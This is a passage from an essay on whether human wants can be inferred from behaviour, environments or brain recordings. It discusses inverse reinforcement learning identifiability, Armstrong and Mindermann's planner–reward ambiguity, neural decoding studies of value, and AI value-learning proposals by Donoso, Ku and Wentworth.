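An experimenter who can design environments freely can provably remove the rest of the ambiguity. The experimenter first makes the agent choose between pairs of states. One environment can contain many pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter can therefore find the best of 1,000 states in ten experiments, and the worst in ten more. The experimenter then makes the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts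 the odds to find where the agent switches. After seven rounds, the experimenter knows every state's reward to within one per cent of the range between the worst and best states' rewards.

Nobody could rearrange the real world like this, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add or remove walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

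People don't always make the best choice, but this can actually help the observer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that sometimes takes every action but takes better ones more often. How much more often shows how much better they are. In a single environment, the reward functions that fit such an agent's behaviour are exactly those of the form

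f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, λ measures how random its choices are, γ is the discount factor, and T gives the probability of each next state s′. The function v measures how good it is to be in each state, counting everything that follows. The observer can choose any v, and each choice gives a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly.

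For example, Nora might press each button half the time in environment 1 because she doesn't care which drink she gets. Or she might love tea but dislike pressing the left button. If v is 10 in the tea state and 0 in the coffee state, the formula makes pressing left 9 worse for her in itself than pressing right. This cancels the advantage of tea, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it comes one step later.

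Environment 2 would separate the two explanations. If she didn't care about the drinks, she would go on pressing at random. If she loved tea and disliked the left button, she would press the right one more often, since it would now give her tea as well. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the rewards, apart from an added constant, if the environments differ enough. Their test is whether the equation

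w(s) − γ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w(s′) = u(s) − γ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) u(s′), for every s and a,

holds only when w or u is constant. Nora's two environments pass. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check.

The observer also has to know both environments, how random the agent's choices are and how much the agent discounts the future. In a small example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), an observer who didn't know the discount factors could find many reward functions that fitted the behaviour, but about 40 per cent of them gave poor results on new tasks.

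*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly an observer can go wrong by learning rewards in one environment and using them in another. Suppose Nora uses a machine with a button that gives tea or coffee with equal probability. Her choices reveal only how much she likes the result on average. An average of 5 could come from 5 for each drink, 10 for tea and 0 for coffee, or −90 for tea and 100 for coffee. The difference doesn't matter while she uses the same machine. But if it is replaced with one that always gives tea, the observer can't tell whether she would want to press the button.

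Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned rewards may be completely wrong for any action whose probable results differ between the two environments. Their proof allows the reward for tea to depend on which button produced it, so watching Nora use a different button wouldn't help. But few people care which button produced their tea, and an observer who assumed that tea is worth the same from any button could learn much more.

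Three papers from 2026 extend these results. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds much the same ambiguity in a single environment that may have infinitely many states and actions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares two mazes with the same kinds of square in different places. A reward function learned in the first maze also works in the second, but one learned in the second may fail in the first, so it matters which environments the observer sees as well as how many. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. If the observer assumes only that she will eventually do about as well as she could have, her behaviour shows which action she prefers in each state, but nothing general about how she ranks the others.

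The results for several environments also assume that the agent has the same reward function in all of them, so that, in the earlier notation, W(b, e₁) = W(b, e₂) for any two environments in the experiment. A holist can accept this if someone rewires Nora's drinks machine for an afternoon, because her wants would still depend on her normal surroundings. But the results can't show whether the same brain would want the same things after a lifetime somewhere else, because they assume that it would. Sometimes no single reward function fits what a person does in two environments. This suggests that something changed, but the change may be in how well they pursued their wants rather than in the wants themselves.

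### Dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose that the observer already knows the environment and the person's entire policy, π. The observer can therefore predict everything she will do and would learn nothing by watching her longer. Armstrong and Mindermann divide the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all her biases and errors and turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour when p(R) = π.

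Take Nora in environment 1, where she always presses the left button and gets tea. She may be rational and want tea. Or she may want coffee and be anti-rational, meaning that she always does whatever is worst by her own standards. In general, let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So every explanation of someone's behaviour has an opposite that makes the same predictions. Changing the wiring wouldn't show which one is right. If Nora noticed the change and switched to the button that now gives tea, her behaviour would fit either a rational person who wanted tea or an anti-rational person who wanted coffee.

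Stranger explanations are also possible. Nora may want nothing and have a planner that would produce the same policy whatever she wanted, or her only reward may be for doing whatever she does. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to conclude that, whatever an AI did for Nora, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible according to some reward function that fits her behaviour.

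When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. By this measure, the opposite of an explanation is about as simple as the original, because its program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. The strange explanations are even simpler, or almost as simple, because any program that describes a planner and a reward function can also calculate the resulting policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into one of the strange explanations.

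A sensible explanation needs more information because it also has to identify which choices are mistakes and how big the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible account of a buyer's preferences would have to explain how much of her offer was due to the number, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about such questions, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* states that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her whole policy. The additional information has to come from what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as rational.

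The claim that sensible explanations are always more complicated is a conjecture, but the argument about opposites doesn't depend on it. That argument requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little to the length of a program, as it does in any ordinary programming language.

One objection is that the argument would also make Occam's razor useless in physics, since we could invent equally simple rivals to physical theories that make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* accepts that no data could distinguish general relativity from such a rival, but says that either would do for making predictions. Prediction isn't our only reason for finding out what people want. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes this contrast with Dennett's intentional stance, which people adopt to predict behaviour. A waiter can use either explanation to predict what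 Nora will order, but he must choose between them if he has to bring her what she wants.

The same problem arises with much more ordinary failings than anti-rationality. Suppose Nora chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) explains such choices by how much she prefers one drink, how much attention she pays to the difference, and which drink she takes by default:

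log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1 = attention × (reward for tea − reward for coffee) + default.

She may prefer tea by 1, pay full attention and have no habit (1 × 1 + 0). She may pay no attention and choose mostly by habit (0 + 1). Or she may prefer coffee by 1 but have a stronger habit of taking tea (1 × −1 + 2). Each sum equals 1, so more choices of the same kind would never separate these possibilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly warns that when companies train language models on people's choices between answers, the resulting systems can be useful, but the rewards they learn do not measure people's welfare.

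Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the environment, so holism can't explain why several sets of values fit the same brain. We therefore can't conclude from the fact that several sets fit that the missing information must be outside the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking to the ancestral environment for help, as a holist might, since behaviour that looks irrational now may have made sense there. They think this would be extremely difficult to do, and that it wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

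### Does it help to see inside the brain?

Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless we also had a way to turn the model into a list of beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied that he was about to publish a post on the subject.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a more hopeful answer with a poker example. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently and could conceivably have a stronger one. Alice calls, so they will show their cards. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be trying to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but they lead to the same decision.

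If Alice ran on a computer program, we could look inside it. One program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance was above a half. Another might estimate her chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. Alice would seem to want the money if she ran the first program and Bob if she ran the second, although she would make the same decision in this hand either way.

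This works only if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that. A program's labels could be misleading, and a brain has none. Here the environment may matter, because a holist will say that what a brain state stands for depends partly on its connections to things like cards and money. But even if we knew what every part of the first program stood for, we could still say that Alice wanted to lose money and always acted against her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by assuming in the example that she is rational.

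With assumptions like that, looking inside a brain can help a lot. We might find that Nora's reward circuits respond strongly to tea and that she learns to press whichever button brings it. Most people would then be confident that she wants tea. They would be assuming that people usually learn to get what they want rather than what they want to avoid. That assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from the description of her brain.

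### Better explanation for whom?

In the 2021 exchange on LessWrong, the commenter reached a similar conclusion by imagining Laplace's demon, a being that can predict the future from perfect knowledge of the physical world. Given Nora's brain, the demon could predict which button she would press without considering what she wanted. It could also predict physical changes inside her brain in far more detail than any psychologist could.

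That was why the commenter asked Ku for whom one account of a person's thoughts is a better explanation than another. People find it useful to explain Nora's behaviour by her wants because they can't calculate what every particle will do. The demon can, so it needs another reason to choose one account of her wants over another. The commenter would tell it to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality", meaning the commenter's standards for when a physical state counts as a belief or a desire.

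Dennett would say that the demon missed a real pattern in Nora's behaviour, just as his Martians missed one on Wall Street. He may be right, but the pattern is the same whether she is a rational person who wants tea or an anti-rational one who wants coffee, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which she is.

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about AI, Charlie Steiner denies that people have a single set of true values. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure often stops being a good one when people try to maximise it. Many people worry that an AI would learn something close to human values and pursue it until it no longer matched them. Steiner objects that this worry assumes a single correct set of values. Humans are physical systems, and we can't infer their preferences without first choosing a model of them and their environment.

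In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that several models of a person's values may be acceptable even when we know the exact state of their brain. He doesn't think we should assume that only one is correct. Instead, an AI should choose between them by learning how people want to be understood. The models may largely agree about ordinary circumstances. Almost any of them would include a mother's wish for her children to do well, for example. But they may disagree about strange circumstances, perhaps including a life spent pressing a button for brain stimulation. Steiner thinks the idea of human preferences stops making sense in the strangest circumstances, so he wants AI to avoid pushing the world toward them. One reader pointed out that this may be impossible if every option is unfamiliar, especially once AI starts inventing new technologies.

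Steiner accepts that his proposal is circular, since the AI has to learn people's preferences about how it should learn their preferences. The AI also needs an initial assumption about how rational people are. If Nora asked to be treated as mostly rational, an AI that assumed she was anti-rational would conclude that she wanted the opposite.

A realist about wants will say that Steiner mistakes facts that are hard to discover for facts that don't exist. Nobody knows how many fish were in the Thames at noon on 1 January 1750, but there was a definite number. A reader of Steiner's first post made this objection, saying Steiner had shown only that a good description of someone's values would be hard to find. Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the assumption that people have a utility function that we could compare an AI's results with.

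The realist is right that difficulty alone proves nothing. But we know what would make a claim about the fish true and lack only the evidence, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole environment and everything Nora would do in it. The realist therefore has to say what else makes it true that she wants tea, rather than being an anti-rational person who wants coffee.

The best answer is probably that some degree of rationality is part of what it is to want something. If a desire is a state that tends to make people do what they think will fulfil it, nobody could always do the opposite of what she wanted, so the anti-rational explanation of Nora is false. Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't derive the assumption of rationality from behaviour and simplicity, but a theory of what desires are might still provide it.

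This answer is less helpful with ordinary mistakes. Suppose a shopper offers more for a bottle of wine because her social security number ends in high digits. Even if people must be mostly rational to want anything, we can't work out from that how much she really wanted to pay. There may be a fact that she wants the wine, but no fact about exactly how much. If so, realists are right about most of what people care about, and Steiner is right about many of the details. Those details could matter a great deal to an AI that had to decide whether to give the wine to her or to someone else.

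## What brain recordings reveal about wants

Researchers can predict some simple choices from brain recordings, better than chance but far from perfectly. To do this, they have relied on knowing what each person saw, was offered or chose. So far, then, recordings can help us find out what someone wants only when combined with information about the person's surroundings.

### Cells and regions that track value

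Neuroscientists began to study economic choices in single brain cells around the turn of the century. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes three groups of cells that they found in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, a region just above the eyes. One group responds to the value of a particular option, such as one of two drinks. Another responds to the value of whichever option the monkey chooses, and the third responds to which option the monkey chooses. Electrically stimulating this region changes what monkeys choose, so the activity seems to help cause the choice.

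Brain scans suggest that people have similar signals. According to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025), activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracks how much people value things as different as food and money, often on a single scale. The ventral striatum, deeper in the brain, responds more to the difference between expected and actual reward, so a strong response there may mean only that something was better than expected.

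Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, asked whether they could predict people's choices from brain activity recorded when nobody was choosing anything. Such a method could be useful when there is no good record of what people choose. But to develop it, the researchers had to relate the brain activity to real choices.

### Two recent decoding studies

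In *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025) recorded from nine people with epilepsy whose doctors had already put electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. In each trial, a patient chose between $10 later and a smaller amount immediately. The electrodes recorded 193 cells in three regions. The researchers used a decoder, a program that learns to predict something, such as a choice, from recorded brain activity. It used the cells' activity just before each decision to predict whether the patient would take the money now or wait.

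Single cells predicted choices poorly. Even at its best moment, the average choice-predicting cell in the orbitofrontal cortex was accurate only about 60 per cent of the time. When Gill and colleagues combined the activity of the cells in each region, accuracy rose to 78 per cent in the orbitofrontal cortex, 72.6 per cent in the amygdala and 73.8 per cent in the hippocampus.

These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The combined decoders used only cells that had already predicted choices in the same experiment, and only each cell's activity from the moment when it predicted best. They also pooled cells from different patients, so 78 per cent is not the accuracy for any single patient's choices.

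LoFaro, Gueguen and colleagues (2025), in *Largely Intact But Less Reliable and Distributed Neural Representations of Subjective Value*, scanned 60 people, 33 of whom were in treatment for opioid addiction. The participants chose between a guaranteed $5 and a lottery that could pay as much as $66 or nothing. Each then received the result of one randomly selected choice, so they had a reason to choose what they really preferred.

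No one can see directly how much a lottery is worth to someone, so LoFaro and colleagues estimated it from the person's choices. When the chance of winning was known, they used the formula

value = p × v^α,

where p is the chance of winning, v is the prize and α measures how willing the person is to take risks. For someone with an α of 0.6, which was about average, an even chance of $20 is worth 0.5 × 20^0.6, or about 3.0, and a certain $5 is worth 5^0.6, or about 2.6. This person would usually play. For a more cautious person with an α of 0.4, the values are about 1.7 and 1.9, so she would usually take the $5.

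LoFaro and colleagues then labelled each lottery as high or low in value for that person and trained a decoder on three-quarters of the scan. The decoder correctly distinguished high from low on the remaining quarter significantly more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, using activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the striatum or the posterior cingulate cortex. It also worked when trained on lotteries with known odds and tested on lotteries with partly hidden odds, which suggests that it had detected something about value that wasn't specific to one type of lottery. The decoder was less reliable for people with an addiction when it used activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

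### Where a decoder gets its labels

In both studies, the labels came from outside the recordings. Gill and colleagues knew which option each patient had chosen. LoFaro and colleagues worked out their labels from people's choices and the lotteries on the screen. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, the values came from what people had offered to pay for things before they were scanned.

Gill and colleagues compared their decoder with one trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can do no better than chance. The comparison shows that the patients' brain activity differed between the two kinds of choice. If someone had instead swapped all the "now" and "later" labels, the decoder would have learned to separate the same two patterns just as well, but with their names reversed. The recordings therefore show that there are two patterns, but the experimenter has to specify which one goes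 with taking the money now.

This need not worry an internalist, because the need for labels supports only the evidential claim, about what an observer has to know, and not the constitutive one. We also need a dictionary to read a foreign language, but that doesn't show that the dictionary helps determine what its speakers mean.

Researchers have also tried to use labels for things people saw to interpret things they imagined. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Product Semantics Translation from Brain Activity via Adversarial Learning*, showed five people 350 pictures of shoes while recording electrical activity from their scalps. Each picture was labelled with the shoe's type and colour, and a program learned to recognise the labels from the recordings. The participants then followed instructions such as "Imagine a high heel you like", and the program altered a picture of a shoe to match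 their brain activity.

Wang and colleagues present this only as a proof of concept, and some of the altered pictures failed even when people were looking at the shoes. The method also works only if imagining a red shoe one likes produces activity similar to seeing a red shoe. Even if it does, the program can describe what a person wants only by the colours and types of shoe in its training pictures, so it could not show that she wanted a pair like her grandmother's.

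*Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025) explores devices that would read value signals from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, as a step towards decoding "goals and desires". Because these signals change with the situation, a decoder has to keep learning as the animal's valuations change. A holist would expect this if wants depend on the surroundings, but an internalist can explain it just as well, since a new situation also changes the brain.

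It may be a mistake to look for a single value signal. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a systematic review, lists as an open question whether people always combine what they know about an option into one overall value before they choose. If they don't, a decoder could still predict their choices, but the "value" it produced would be a convenient summary rather than something their brains had calculated.

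### Inferring a want from an active region

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned against inferring a person's mental state from activity in a brain region, a kind of argument known as reverse inference. Suppose a scan shows that Nora's ventral striatum becomes active when she sees a picture of a cake. This region is active when people want things, but that isn't enough to conclude that she wants cake. Experiments usually measure how often a region is active when people are in a certain mental state. To infer the state from the activity, we also need to know how often the region is active when people aren't in that state.

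Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of trials in which people want what they see, but also in 30 per cent of the others, and that they want what they see in one trial out of five. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that someone wants what she sees, given that the region is active, is

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.4.

So although the region usually responds when people want something, it is active more often in trials where they don't. If it were active in only 1 per cent of those trials, the probability that someone wants something when the region is active would be about 95 per cent.

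Many brain signals are less selective than that. In Gill and colleagues' study, 84 per cent of the orbitofrontal cells that predicted either the choice or its difficulty predicted both. A change in one of these cells' activity might mean that the patient was about to take the money, or only that she found the decision hard. Value signals are also widespread. LoFaro and colleagues cite earlier research that detected signals of reward in over 80 per cent of the brain.

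An experiment with pictures of food shows how a reverse inference could go wrong. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, Sambuco and Versace (2026) scanned 23 people while they looked at photographs of tasty food, each in a red or yellow frame. One colour meant they could have some orange juice, and the other meant they couldn't. The colour that meant juice varied between participants, and the same photographs appeared in both kinds of frame. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded much more strongly when the frame meant juice. This response was even stronger than its response to erotic pictures or pictures of mutilated bodies.

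An observer who knew only that Nora was looking at a cake and that her nucleus accumbens was active might therefore conclude that she wanted the cake, when she was expecting orange juice. The observer would also need to know what the frame meant. Nora had learned this, so the information was in her brain, but not in the activity of that one region. The case is evidence against reading wants from a single region, but not against internalism. It concerns "wanting" in Berridge's sense, which can differ from liking and from what people say they want.

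### Training AI on brain data

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes using brain recordings to train foundation models, the large AI systems that people adapt to many tasks. Companies already use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers that people prefer. Donoso thinks this method is imperfect because a rating reflects only part of how someone evaluates an answer. He proposes a counterpart, which he calls reinforcement learning from human brain, that would also use brain signals.

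His argument starts from what he calls the generative brain principle. Let B(t) be everything a person's brain does over time, A(t) the actions other people can observe, and B*(t) the part of the brain's activity that a scanner records. All voluntary actions come from the brain, so he treats A(t) as a projection of B(t), as a shadow is a projection of a solid object. If B*(t) were good enough, we could in principle reconstruct everything a person ever wrote from it. That would be pointless because we already have the text, but B*(t) might also contain information that never shows up in what people do.

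This is plausible for valuation. Someone who gives two answers four stars each may have liked one much more, and a scan might pick up the difference. But the paper is theoretical, and Donoso doesn't claim to have trained a foundation model this way. The proposal also makes assumptions about valuation signals that could easily be false.

A stronger signal doesn't necessarily mean a better answer by the person's own standards. An unexpectedly flattering answer might produce a large response in the striatum even if the person would rather have had an honest one. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* warns that strong activity there doesn't directly measure how well off someone is. It also describes a different standard, which no current scan measures, based on what people would prefer if they were free of errors and lapses of self-control.

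Another assumption is that we know what the signal is a response to. If Nora is reading an answer about rivers, the trainers have to connect her brain activity with that answer, and not with the noise of the scanner or the thought of lunch. As in the decoding studies, they make this connection by knowing what was on the screen. Donoso accepts that brain data would supplement text and other ordinary data rather than replace them, so his models would still learn about the world in the usual way.

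The generative brain principle also leaves the dispute about holism open. Oscar and his double on Twin Earth have matching brains, so perfect recordings would let us reconstruct the same sentence, "I want a real diamond", for both. If Putnam is right, the sentence is about different minerals on the two planets. In that case, even if brain recordings let us recover every word a person ever wrote, we would still have to look at her surroundings to know what some of the words referred to.

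### The brain as a record of its surroundings

The best argument for relying on the brain alone is that it contains a lot of information about the world around it. Nora's brain stores memories of Ruth's face, the way to the river, the price of tea and thousands of English words. An observer who could read all this might work out where and when Nora lived, what the people around her were like and what she usually drank, without ever visiting her town.

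In the notation used earlier, the observer knows the internal state b and wants to find W(b, e), what Nora wants in her actual environment e. Suppose the observer's background knowledge rules out every environment except e for a brain in state b. Then the observer can infer e from b and work out W(b, e), so Nora's brain state would be sufficient evidence of what she wants.

But W(b, e) could still differ from W(b, e₂) for some other environment e₂. A doctor can often tell by looking that a mark on someone's arm is a mosquito bite, because she knows that nothing else in the area leaves marks like it. The mark is still a mosquito bite only because a mosquito made it. Similarly, an observer might be able to read everyone's wants from their brains even if holism were true. Success at brain reading therefore can't refute the constitutive claim, nor can difficulty establish it.

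The observer's background knowledge includes knowledge about the world. To tell from Oscar's brain in 1750 that he drank H2O, she has to know that the clear liquid in rivers is H2O, a fact not recorded in his brain. If she knew that an exact duplicate of Oscar lived on a planet with XYZ in its rivers, she couldn't tell from the brain alone which man she was looking at. For actual people this hardly matters, because we have no reason to think such a planet exists.

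Errors in the brain's record matter more. The duplicate of Nora created last night has detailed memories of a childhood by a river she never saw, and an observer who trusted them would be wrong about where she came from. Ordinary people also misremember, and their brains often have no record of facts they never noticed, such as that the man who sold them a diamond was a fraud. To find out whether they got the diamond they wanted, we have to examine the stone itself.

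Researchers have mapped the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain, but not of a whole human brain. Suppose an observer knew only which cells in the fly's brain connect to which, and not where any of them led outside it. She might find that one group of cells strongly excites another, but she couldn't tell whether this made the fly eat, escape or clean its wings. If she learned that the first group received signals from the taste organs and the second moved the mouthparts, feeding would be an obvious guess.

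The fly's senses and muscles are inside its body, so this is a reason to study more than the brain, but not to give up internalism. However, to learn that a taste cell responds to sugar, an observer has to put sugar on it or know something about the cell's chemistry. The observer would then face the diet cola question again, because a cell that responds to sugar may also respond to a sweetener.

### Ku's procedure

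June Ku's method for giving an AI ethical goals is more ambitious than a decoder because it is meant to find what a person values without anyone labelling the brain data first.

The AI first looks for a decision algorithm that matches the causal structure of the brain. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a function f has to assign each brain state to a state of the algorithm, so that two ways of working out what happens next always agree:

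f(next brain state) = the algorithm's next state, starting from f(brain state).

For example, f might assign one state of Nora's brain to "wants tea and believes the left button gives tea". If the algorithm goes from there to "decides to press the left button", then her brain's next state must be one that f assigns to that decision. This condition is strict because it covers what her brain would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

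Many algorithms might still pass. Ku prefers one that compresses the brain's behaviour, which means it describes much of what the brain does in a short form. The algorithm should also be charitable, which means that, as far as possible, it represents the person's beliefs as fitting together and her decisions as serving her goals. Charity rules out the suggestion that Nora wants coffee but always acts against her wishes, which behaviour and simplicity couldn't rule out. But charity needs limits. If we were too charitable to the shopper whose social security number affected her offer for a bottle of wine, we would conclude that she really wanted to pay more because of the number.

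Next, the AI works out how Nora's values would change if she made better decisions by her own standards. It simulates many ways she might develop, and gives more weight to those that are more likely, where she decides better, and where she remains recognisably the same person. This is meant to screen out changes unrelated to her standards. One reader objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku answered that a change counts as a distortion if it doesn't come from satisfying the person's own standards for deciding what to value.

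The AI only then works out what Nora's values refer to in the world, so that it can compare them with Ruth's. If Nora and a woman on Twin Earth had matching brains, the AI would attribute the same algorithm to both, but it could still conclude that they wanted different minerals when each asked for a diamond.

Ku's procedure uses a causal model of the world as well as brain data. In this first version, Ku also assumes that either an all-knowing source or the AI's own model has already settled how to divide the world into things and events.

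That assumption affects the result. Suppose Nora prefers tea to coffee and Ruth prefers coffee to tea, so they disagree about one pair of outcomes. If the model lists tea in a red cup and tea in a blue cup separately, they disagree about two pairs, though neither of them cares about cups. A method that measures disagreement by counting such pairs would then give them a higher score. A reader raised this sort of problem, and Ku's outline doesn't solve it.

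A holist can accept most of the procedure but object to the order of the steps. Ku chooses the algorithm based on how the brain would respond to any possible input, so identical brains always get the same algorithm. On a long-arm view, what makes a brain state a preference, and what it is a preference for, may depend on its normal effects in the world. The AI would then have to use its model of the world when choosing the algorithm, not only afterwards.

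### Finding people's values within a model of the world

A commenter in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* suggested that an AI infer people's values while working out where those values belong in its model of the world, rather than inferring them first and fitting them into the model later. The AI could use any information about people, including brain scans, but it would only have to predict facts on a human scale, such as what someone will order, and not what every nerve cell will do.

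Suppose the AI has seen Nora's shopping lists, watched her boil the kettle and heard her complain when the shop ran out of tea. It already has a model of the world that includes tea, kettles and shops. The simplest way to explain the evidence may be to include in that model a woman who wants tea. The AI doesn't have to identify a desire first and then work out what it is for. For the same reason, a mistake about the world can lead to a mistake about Nora. If the AI wrongly thought the tea packets contained medicine, it might conclude that she was ill.

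An AI that learned in this way would still see only a small part of what Nora cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than they can show by what they do. He argues that an AI could infer some of a person's values from their other values, because human values have a rational structure. If Nora wants Ruth to be healthy and believes that smoking is harmful, she probably wants Ruth to stop smoking, even if she has never mentioned it. To infer this, the AI would have to know Nora's beliefs about the world as well as her values. If she thought smoking was good for people, the AI should draw a different conclusion.

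In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes a difficulty for both approaches. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but nothing in the pictures draws his attention to it. He would probably rank that world about as highly as an otherwise similar one without the genocide, even though he would much prefer the second. An AI that relied on his rankings would learn what he thinks of the pictures, but he cares about what happens to the people.

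According to Wentworth, people's values depend on latent variables, which are things their model of the world includes but they don't directly observe. Nora wants Ruth to be happy. She can see Ruth smile, but she infers the happiness, and she wouldn't be content if Ruth smiled but was miserable. To act on Nora's values, an AI has to find what in its own model corresponds to "Ruth's happiness" in hers. Its model may be much more accurate than Nora's and divide the world up differently.

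The man who sits up all night in the old house wants to see a ghost, but an accurate model of the house has no ghosts in it, so nothing in the model corresponds to what he wants. Other wants could correspond to more than one thing. Oscar's model in 1750 has one clear liquid that people drink, but an AI that knew about both planets would have two in its model. It would have to decide whether his desire for water was about H2O alone or about either liquid, a question that Putnam and Woodling answer differently.

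Internalists can accept the pointers problem as Wentworth describes it, since a person's model of the world could be entirely in her head. An AI fetching Oscar a drink could bring him H2O, which would satisfy his desire on either view, without deciding what the desire was about. If only XYZ was left, the AI would have to find out whether he was just thirsty or cared what he was drinking, and the easiest way might be to explain the difference and ask him.
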